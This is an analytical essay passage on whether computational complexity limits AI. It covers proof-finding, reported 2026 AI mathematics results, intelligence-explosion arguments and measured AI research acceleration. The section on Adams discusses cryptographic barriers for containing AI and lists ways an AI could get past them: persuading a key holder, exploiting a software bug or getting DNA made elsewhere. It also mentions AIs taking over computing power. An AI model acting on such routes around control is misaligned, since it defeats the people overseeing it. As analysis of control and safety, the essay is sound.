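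Complexity theory is also poorly suited to questions about a single target. If human behaviour is one fixed distribution and some program of the permitted size matches it, then a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program is efficient. Likewise, for any single instance of the travelling salesman problem, some program solves it efficiently by printing the stored answer. A hardness theorem would need a family of possible minds, varied enough to include hard cases but similar enough that all count as human-like, and nobody has described such a family.

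## The claim that finding proofs will stay hard for machines

Finding mathematical proofs is a much narrower ability than human-like intelligence, and logicians can define it exactly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue that settling open mathematical questions will remain difficult for computers, for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. Since then, AI models have produced claimed answers to hundreds of open questions, so readers can now compare the prediction with what has happened.

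### The argument from provability

The argument has four premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics.
2. The complexity of the provability problem measures how difficult it is to find proofs. This is the problem of deciding whether a given statement follows from given axioms.
3. The provability problem has very high complexity, both for the axioms mathematicians use and for many weaker ones.
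4. No computer that people can build and use can decide arbitrary instances of a problem with such high complexity.

Dean and Naibo conclude that AI will not make open questions substantially easier to settle. James Lighthill and Michael Rabin used similar reasoning in the 1970s against early hopes for automated mathematics.

The standard axioms of set theory are enough for nearly all current mathematics. For these axioms the provability problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every statement, however long it runs. One proof starts from Turing's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop:

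1. "This program stops" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.
2. If the program stops, a record of its run amounts to a proof of the statement.
3. If the program never stops, the statement is false, so it has no proof, assuming that the axioms prove no false statements of this kind.
4. An algorithm for provability would therefore decide which programs stop.

Some weaker systems are decidable but still intractable, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Michael Fischer and Rabin proved in 1974 that for some constant c, every algorithm that decides this arithmetic needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statement of each sufficiently large length n. If c were 0.1, some statements of 50 symbols would take more than 4 billion steps and some of 100 symbols more than 10³⁰⁸, provided the bound already held at those lengths. Even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", a polynomial-time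 algorithm for deciding provability would imply that P = NP.

### Gödel's question about short proofs

The provability problem is undecidable because proofs can be arbitrarily long. Mathematicians need proofs short enough to write down, so a closer model of their task is deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is decidable because a program can check every string of up to n symbols. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of length 1,000.

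Gödel (1956), in *The Gödel Letter*, considered a machine that determines whether a statement has a proof of n symbols. He asked John von Neumann how fast the number of steps must grow with n on the best possible machine. Gödel thought it quite possible that it grows only as n or n². At n², with a constant factor of 1, a proof length of 1,000 symbols would require about a million steps. A machine could then replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, because the mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further.

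The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart considers its question the first formulation of P versus NP in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*. Buss (1995) proved that the bounded problem is NP-complete in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. The certificate is the proof, which a program can check line by line. If P = NP, the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, though perhaps with a larger exponent than Gödel hoped for.

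Buss also proved Gödel's claim that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. This bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it is far too weak to show that finding proofs is hard. So for proofs short enough to be useful, Dean and Naibo's argument can't rely on undecidability and has to assume P ≠ NP.

### Three successes before 2024

Dean and Naibo discuss three formerly open questions that computers had settled. They argue that in each case the computer used brute force, generating and testing candidates, on a statement of low logical complexity.

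They use the term to mean a statement that some finite object exists with a property that a program can check. An example is "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes." If this is true, a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually prove it. Goldbach's conjecture is the opposite claim, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search could refute it by finding a counterexample but could never prove it, because there is always another number to test. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is even more complex, since no single example could prove or refute it.

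The first case is Herbert Robbins's question from the 1930s of whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker showed that they are enough if they imply that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. William McCune's program EQP found such a pair and a 13-line derivation after eight days and 2.6 million attempts at rewriting equations.

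The second case concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham asked whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver in 2016 to show that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 has 3,745 variables, and the proof takes up 200 terabytes.

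The third case concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2 in which no three strings add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 00, 01 and 02 cannot all be in the same cap set. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs that rank all the strings of a given length. A fixed routine then built a set by adding strings in that order, skipping any that would break the rule. FunSearch gave the programs that produced the largest sets back to the model as examples. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a cap set of 512 strings of length 8, up from the previous record of 496.

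"Brute force" is a very broad term for these searches. A mathematician who tries ideas and discards the ones that fail is also generating and testing. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of strings of length 8, and FunSearch tried a few million programs. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the searches succeeded only because they skipped nearly all the possibilities, and that nobody can fully explain why this worked.

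A search through proofs can in principle establish any provable statement, whatever its logical complexity, because "a proof of this statement exists" is then true and has low complexity. Dean and Naibo granted this but expected such searches to remain very difficult for famous problems. Their theorems don't imply this forecast about future programs.

### AI results in 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May an unreleased model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as the number of points in the plane increases. A single arrangement of points can't refute a claim about growth, so a disproof has to cover arbitrarily large arrangements. In August the company published ten more results on long-standing problems. In a statement quoted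 in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

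OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported on 29 November that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

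The table lists the best-known claims from the autumn. The reported checks come from International Business Times for the zeta function, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* for Navier–Stokes and Kakeya, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* for the exponential time hypothesis, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* for Yang–Mills theory.

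| Claim | What the proof has to cover | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion | Motion in continuous space and time | Lean proof, but it doesn't match the written paper |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Infinitely many possible zeros | None when OpenAI released it |
| The Kakeya conjecture, about shapes in which a needle can point in every direction | Every number of dimensions | None reported, but OpenAI released the proof so that experts could study it |
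| The exponential time hypothesis is false | 3-SAT formulas of every size | Lean proof, with an independent review still to come in late October |
| Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists mathematically | Fields in continuous space and time | Lean proof, accepted by five physicists on 10 November |

A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code. People still have to confirm that this statement is the one they care about. For Navier–Stokes, Anders Hansen of Cambridge thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. The Yang–Mills committee accepted that the code matched the claim but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the million-dollar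 prize problem excludes.

The claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is an algorithm for 3-SAT that, for every positive ε, takes fewer than 2^(εn) steps once n is large enough. The algorithm isn't polynomial, so it wouldn't settle P versus NP. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading the review with Ryan Williams, and all three stressed that their participation doesn't certify the proof. If the proof is right, many other hardness results would lose the assumption they rest on, including the limit on how quickly a program can find nearly shortest tours in the plane. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* quotes OpenAI's caution that practical improvements will take significant further research.

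If these claims hold, they don't fit Dean and Naibo's description of what computers can settle. None of them, as stated, is a claim that a finite object with a checkable property exists. The exponential time hypothesis comes closest, because an algorithm is a finite object, but no program can confirm by testing that an algorithm is fast on formulas of every size. Dean and Naibo themselves listed Navier–Stokes as a substantial open question.

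It is harder to say whether the models used brute force. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 cooperating agents for almost four days on Navier–Stokes. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that the company used their ideas and about $15 million of computing power. OpenAI denied the allegations. An effort on that scale could include a lot of trial and error, but $2,000 for ten results would not pay for much exhaustive search.

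Dean and Naibo contrast brute force with analogies, ideas from other fields and new theories. The Yang–Mills proof doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. But people can't survey the result, as Dean and Naibo describe, since the Lean version runs to about a million lines.

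### The questions mathematicians choose

The weakest premise is that the complexity of provability measures how hard it is to find proofs. That complexity describes an infinite class of statements, and nobody will ever ask about almost all of them. Dean and Naibo raise this objection themselves and consider it important. They compare the questions mathematicians choose with Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ᵐ − 1 and are much easier to test for primality than other numbers of the same size.

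For an odd prime m, the test starts with 4 and takes m − 2 steps. Each step squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by the Mersenne number 2ᵐ − 1. The Mersenne number is prime exactly when the last remainder is 0. For 31, which is 2⁵ − 1, the remainders are 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime.

Dean and Naibo call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to statements that mathematicians are likely to pose, and know of no systematic attempt at one. Until somebody develops it, the premise assumes an answer to the main point in dispute. The way mathematicians select questions could make them easier or harder than arbitrary ones. Mathematicians prefer questions that connect with methods they know, which probably makes those questions easier. But a question becomes a famous open problem only if people have failed to answer it for years.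 Those failures are evidence that it is hard for people, and weaker evidence that it is hard for a machine with different strengths.

The October release is imperfect evidence about this. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Answers to such questions are weak evidence of how well the model can answer the ones people choose. However, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found answers in the release to 16 problems he had worked on for years.

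Dividing the 372 groups of results by the 4,000 attempted problems also doesn't give a success rate, because one group can contain several papers and OpenAI published only results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

### Hard for everyone, or equally hard for machines

Dean and Naibo's conclusion combines two claims. One is that settling open questions is hard for every system, in the sense that no method can settle them all. This follows from undecidability, and nothing in 2026 counts against it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the October release contained no solutions to the five remaining Millennium Prize problems. Witten guesses that the unsolved second part of one of them, the Yang–Mills problem, is "pretty far off".

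The other claim is that open questions won't be substantially easier to settle with AI than without it. No theorem about provability implies this, because a lower bound that applies to every algorithm doesn't determine how the algorithms compare.

Suppose finding a proof with n key steps takes a person 2ⁿ attempts. A machine that works in the same way but faster can find only slightly longer proofs, which is the kind of barrier Dean and Naibo have in mind. But if the machine is better at judging which steps are promising and needs only 1.5ⁿ attempts, it can find a proof with 171 key steps in the number of attempts a person needs for 100, even if it is no faster. Both still need exponential time, and the provability problem is still undecidable.

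Dean and Naibo wrote that if automated methods resolved a long-standing open question, that would be highly relevant to their argument, and in 2024 they knew of no high-profile case. They forecast that AI would not make open questions substantially easier to settle. That forecast was wrong if even a modest share of the 2026 results survives checking. Much of the remaining work is checking and understanding the proofs.

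## The claim that complexity limits superhuman AI

Dean and Naibo made a forecast about one ability, finding proofs. Other writers have used complexity to argue against a much larger prospect, an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds people. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In 1993 the science fiction author Vernor Vinge expected each new generation of machines to take less time to create than the one before. People often use "hard takeoff" to mean the fastest version of such an explosion, in which AI goes far beyond human level almost at once.

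### Naam's design problem

Ramez Naam argued against a hard takeoff in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. The updated version of one, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, starts with chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but chemists still can't solve the exact equations for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. In the other post, which Gwern quotes, Naam wrote that creating minds is very likely a nonlinear problem too, so a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as one of intelligence 1.

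In his original example, Naam assumed that designing intelligence is an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Suppose the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2. If a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work and the AI can do 2 units, the best mind it can build has intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of its own. But by the same rule, the team could only have built a mind of intelligence 1, and Naam assumed that it had built one of intelligence 2.

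The updated post has different figures, which remove the contradiction. If a team of intelligence 1 built an AI of intelligence 2, it must have done 2² = 4 units of work, so a designer of intelligence N can do 4N units. The AI can then build a successor of intelligence √8, or 2.83, 41% more than its own. That successor can build one of intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19%. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence approaches 4, twice that of the first AI.

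Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, plotted the same process for other degrees of difficulty. Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. The middle column of the table below gives the ceiling on intelligence for several cases, as a multiple of the original team's. The last column describes what happens if designers can add to earlier work instead of starting again.

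| Work needed for intelligence N | Ceiling if every generation starts from scratch and has the same time | Growth of intelligence with time t if work accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| N | none, since it doubles every generation | exponential |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 | like t¹⁰ |
| N^1.5 | 8 | like t² |
| N² | 4 | like t |
| N³ | 2.8 | like √t |
| eᴺ | 3.1 | roughly like log t |

The ceilings depend on a fixed deadline. An AI of intelligence 4 that worked four times as long could do 64 units of work and build a mind of intelligence 8. If work accumulates, there is no ceiling in any row. In the N² case, each further unit of intelligence takes work proportional to N, but the AI also works at a speed proportional to N, so its intelligence rises at a constant rate. Even with the deadline, a difficulty of N^1.1 leads to a mind 2,048 times as intelligent as the team, which most people would still call a takeoff.

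Gwern objected that an AI can copy itself using almost no resources, so it never has to settle for a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern also objected that Naam's curves hold computing power fixed, except for hardware the AI designs for itself, when an AI might also buy, build or take over more.

The larger weakness is that no theorem gives the exponent. Complexity classes apply to problems with formally defined inputs and outputs, and "design a mind of intelligence N" isn't one, because nobody has defined the scale. Naam's argument is an analogy with chemistry. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, makes a more cautious argument. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that returns diminish in machine design as they do in chess, but says we can't know. In one version of diminishing returns, intelligence grows at a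 rate proportional to its own logarithm, so improvement is only twice as fast at an intelligence of a million as at a thousand. The author concludes that Good's "unquestionably" is unjustified and that the burden of proof is on those who believe in an intelligence explosion. This is the strongest form of the argument, because it claims only that diminishing returns are a serious possibility.

Naam also argued from Intel's experience. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones, and the time each doubling took stayed roughly constant. That counts against the idea that any such loop must explode, but the growth was still exponential, while Naam's N² model predicts that it would level off. Intel also kept adding researchers and equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,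 Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors takes ever more research effort.

In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) called both of Naam's posts excellent but disagreed with them. He compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

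### Myhrvold and Adams on hard problems

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote in a passage that Gwern quotes that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers. He concluded that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. He also described intelligence as a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity, and expected plenty of them to remain beyond automation.

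As with Dean and Naibo's argument, the theorems Myhrvold relied on apply to every algorithm. If human thinking is a form of computation, they limit people as much as machines, so they can't show that some work can be done only by people. Myhrvold's own examples also suggest that complexity isn't the obstacle. He thought it would be a long time before machines could run over rough ground or read body language, which most people do without effort, and he acknowledged that machines had mastered chess and Go, which complexity theorists classify as hard.

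Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, applies hardness to AI safety in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition. Hardness has a technical definition that applies to any computing system, however clever. Adams suggests that people who want barriers around AI should build them from hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even without such barriers, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain an AI on all sides, as they do people. He admits he has no exact translation of cryptography into AI safety, but he thinks anyone who calls for extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, should first offer a theory as rigorous as computational complexity.

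The proposal to build barriers is the stronger half of his argument. Suppose a machine that makes DNA accepts only digitally signed orders, and the private key is on a device that the AI can't reach. If the signature scheme is sound, the AI can't forge an order, however intelligent it is. It could still persuade the key's owner to sign, find a bug in the machine's software, or get the DNA made elsewhere. The difficulty of forging a signature doesn't prevent any of these, so engineers have to block them by other means.

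Naturally occurring hard problems provide much less protection. Programs solve many large practical instances of Adams's three examples, the travelling salesman problem, SAT and the knapsack problem. People face these problems too and have still built hydrogen bombs. An agent can therefore be boxed in, in Adams's sense, and still be extremely dangerous.

His remark about definitions seems right, but it counts equally against Naam's argument, in which N is an amount of intelligence that nobody knows how to measure.

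### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern filled in the gaps in Naam's and Myhrvold's reasoning and got an argument with eight steps. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only for small instances.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
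5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences in total.

Gwern disputes the argument's premises but accepts that the conclusion follows from them. Strictly, it doesn't, because the argument begins with a claim about "most tasks" and ends with one about everything an AI does. An AI could have large effects by doing the minority of tasks that are easy. Naam also never defended the conclusion. He called the arrival of human-level digital minds "a big deal" and denied only that they would improve explosively. Gwern's objections to the later steps therefore leave much of Naam's position unanswered.

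The claim that most tasks are hard assumes that an agent needs exact answers even in the worst case. Delivery firms, chip designers and biologists seldom need them. Gwern adds that an AI can take on tasks that people can't or won't do, such as working out where a photograph was taken using only the image. The difficulty of beating people at their own tasks doesn't matter for these new tasks.

Agents can also solve some large instances. Nearly every agent must plan a sequence of actions, and a program can translate this task into SAT. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planner handled a standard test problem with 989,250 possible actions. The resulting formula had almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the search took 14.5 seconds. The solver never had to backtrack, so this instance was easy despite its size.

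Gwern replies to the third step that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously in speed. He adds that thousands or millions of times more computing power can "overcome the asymptotic". He overstates this, because with a 2ⁿ algorithm, a million times more computing power adds only about 20 to n. As with the search for proofs, the third step is nearly right when both agents use the same exponential method, but it fails when one has a better method.

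Small improvements often bring disproportionately large rewards, especially in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Gwern points out that shipping companies keep only a few per cent of their revenue as profit. Suppose a firm spends half its revenue on deliveries and keeps 3% as profit. Cutting the cost of deliveries by 2% then saves 1% of revenue and raises profit by a third. But sometimes there is little room for improvement. Nagata's tour of 1.9 million places is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour, so no AI could shorten it by more than that.

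Small advantages can also compound into large ones. Gwern suggests that scientific output may be the product of several factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. With ten such factors, a 10% improvement in each multiplies the output by about 2.6. He also compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak with Komodo, a leading chess program of 2016, whose rating implies that it would score 94% against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. These examples refute the fifth step as a general rule, but they don't show that an AI's advantages will grow. Rivals can copy a better method, and an advantage in one task doesn't always help in the next.

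Gwern goes too far when he applies this to people. He writes that tiny absolute differences in intelligence are critical to who becomes rich or poor. Scores on intelligence tests predict income, but account for a modest part of its variation.

The seventh step doesn't account for how easy it is to copy software. Training a world-class Go player takes more than 15 years, while copying a Go program onto another computer takes minutes. Gwern's best example is an uploaded human brain, which would be no better at NP-hard problems than the original person. Yet society would change radically if millions of such minds could run on cheap hardware.

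More copies don't always mean proportionally more progress, though. If a tenth of a project has to happen one stage after another, even unlimited copies can't finish it more than ten times as fast. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots. In a later post on swarms of AI agents, Naam argued that they are less effective than many people believe, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

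Gwern says that any one of his objections "destroys the argument". Any one of them does defeat an attempt to prove that the consequences of AI must be small, but they are only weak evidence about whether the consequences will be large.

### Predicting chaotic systems

On Reddit, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who said they studied complexity theory, agreed with only part of Gwern's essay. They accepted the usual objections about constant factors, worst cases and unproved conjectures, but wrote that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. They said chaotic systems provide many examples, so AI might never be able to predict them really well.

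In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. One simple chaotic system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 leads to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the point. Someone who knows the first 50 binary digits can tell whether the number will be below one half for the next 49 steps, but can't predict anything after that. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only ten steps.

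This limit comes from missing information, not from computation. The prediction is trivial given enough digits, but no amount of computing power can make up for missing ones. The commenter was right that an AI couldn't predict such systems far ahead, though the usual reason isn't a complexity class. Some systems are also computationally hard to predict. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving under suitable forces can simulate a Turing machine. No algorithm can answer every question about such a particle's long-term behaviour, even given its exact starting state.

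Gwern replied with a saying that Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The saying has some merit, because small pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, and a controller can keep the system on course using only short-term predictions, updated after each push. But the controller needs good sensors and has to act faster than errors grow. Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which nobody controls, although forecasts have improved greatly since his lecture in about 1950.

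The commenter didn't think that hard problems make AI safe. They expected that even a galaxy-sized quantum computer might be unable to determine who would win under perfect play from a random Go position. An AI doesn't need to do this to beat people at Go, because people can't do it either. Gwern objected that this leaves open whether AI and people are equally powerful, since neither can solve the hard cases.

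In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation, and plausibly human brains too, so it implies nothing about the differences between people and machines. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

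The two also argued about encryption. The commenter imagined two devices connected by a wire and running only a text editor and RSA, and argued that even a superintelligent AI couldn't read the messages without breaking RSA or getting physical access to a device. Gwern answered that real attackers go after the devices. Both can be right, because the commenter was arguing that an AI wouldn't be omnipotent and Gwern that it could still win.

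### Omnipotence, superiority and self-improvement

People have drawn at least three conclusions from complexity about superhuman AI, and only one of them follows.

It follows that no AI will be omnipotent. Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide which programs stop is enough to show this, without any unproven assumptions. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, there are also ordinary messages that no feasible AI could decrypt without the key. The conclusion is modest, and another participant in the Reddit thread replied that nobody had claimed otherwise. It still has some use, because anyone whose scenario depends on extraordinary abilities has to explain where the information and computing power would come from. The commenter's examples are deducing the laws of physics from a single frame of video and predicting exactly how people will respond to an AI's political moves.

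The limits that computational complexity sets would prevent AI from greatly exceeding people only if people were already close to those limits, and they are not. In Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment, for example, people usually failed at knapsack instances that a computer can solve almost instantly.

The commenter also expected a kind of equality because anyone with enough time, pencils and paper can carry out any algorithm by hand, so people might be able to understand whatever an AI does if it were slowed down by a factor of, say, a million. But at that rate a person would need 11.6 days to follow one second of the AI's thinking, and more than 2,700 years for a day of it. Gwern added that people have far too little memory to simulate a much larger mind, and that writing things down doesn't make up for having fewer neurons.

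Diminishing returns don't rule out a large gap between AI and people either. A mouse has 284 times as many neurons as a fly, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern thinks that intelligence rises much more slowly than neuron count, yet people went to the moon and drove many species to extinction. The comparison is loose, because nobody can measure how many times as intelligent a mouse is as a fly, and elephants have three times as many neurons as people. But it is a reason not to assume that small gains in intelligence have small consequences.

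It also doesn't follow that self-improvement must stall, though it might. The commenter imagined that people take 50 years to build a human-level AI, which then needs 100 years to double the quality of its own design. Whether something like this happens depends on how quickly AI research gets harder compared with how much each improvement helps, and complexity theory doesn't provide either number. Gwern also notes that Good and Vinge only needed improvement to end well above the human level, not to continue forever. In Naam's model, improvement with the same kind of diminishing returns can end at either 3 or 2,048 times the original team's intelligence.

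### Measured returns to AI research

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a question that researchers can measure. They use algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Progress is a self-sustaining acceleration if A's percentage growth rate rises as A rises, without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. The condition is

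ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

Here Ȧ is the speed at which efficiency improves and C is the capability of the AI. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The product measures the feedback loop, in which better algorithms improve the AI, which then finds further improvements to the algorithms.

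If the sum is 0.8, for example, a 10% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by about 8%. Progress gets faster in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate falls. The version of Naam's model in which work accumulates fits the same framework. If difficulty is N^p, the corresponding elasticity is 2 − p, which is 0 for quadratic difficulty and 1 for linear difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. The inputs are very uncertain. Published estimates for the growth of overall algorithmic efficiency range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. If research effort triples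 every year, the estimated return to research is 1.1 with the lower figure and 2.1 with the higher one.

The loop could also strengthen for a while and then stall. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part eventually needed no computing power, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI is likely to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check.

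Naam reached a similar conclusion, with a larger margin, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 15% and 9% imply a factor of about 1.7. He no longer relied mainly on an analogy with chemistry. He cited internal OpenAI data showing that, without human help, the company's models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He contrasted this with a coding benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on which a leading model succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours. Naam acknowledges that the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

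METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that this estimate is very uncertain and that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

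A doubling within a year counts against the idea that AI research had already begun to stall. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the result doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's inputs were growing too. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that spending on computing power has grown even faster than the models' capabilities. METR's finding that compute growth hadn't sped up doesn't rebut this objection, since a constant growth rate still means much more compute every year. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

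The speed of progress alone can't settle the question. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number for AI research like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it exceeds 1, improvements amplify one another. In this model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

To estimate such quantities better, Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating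 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.
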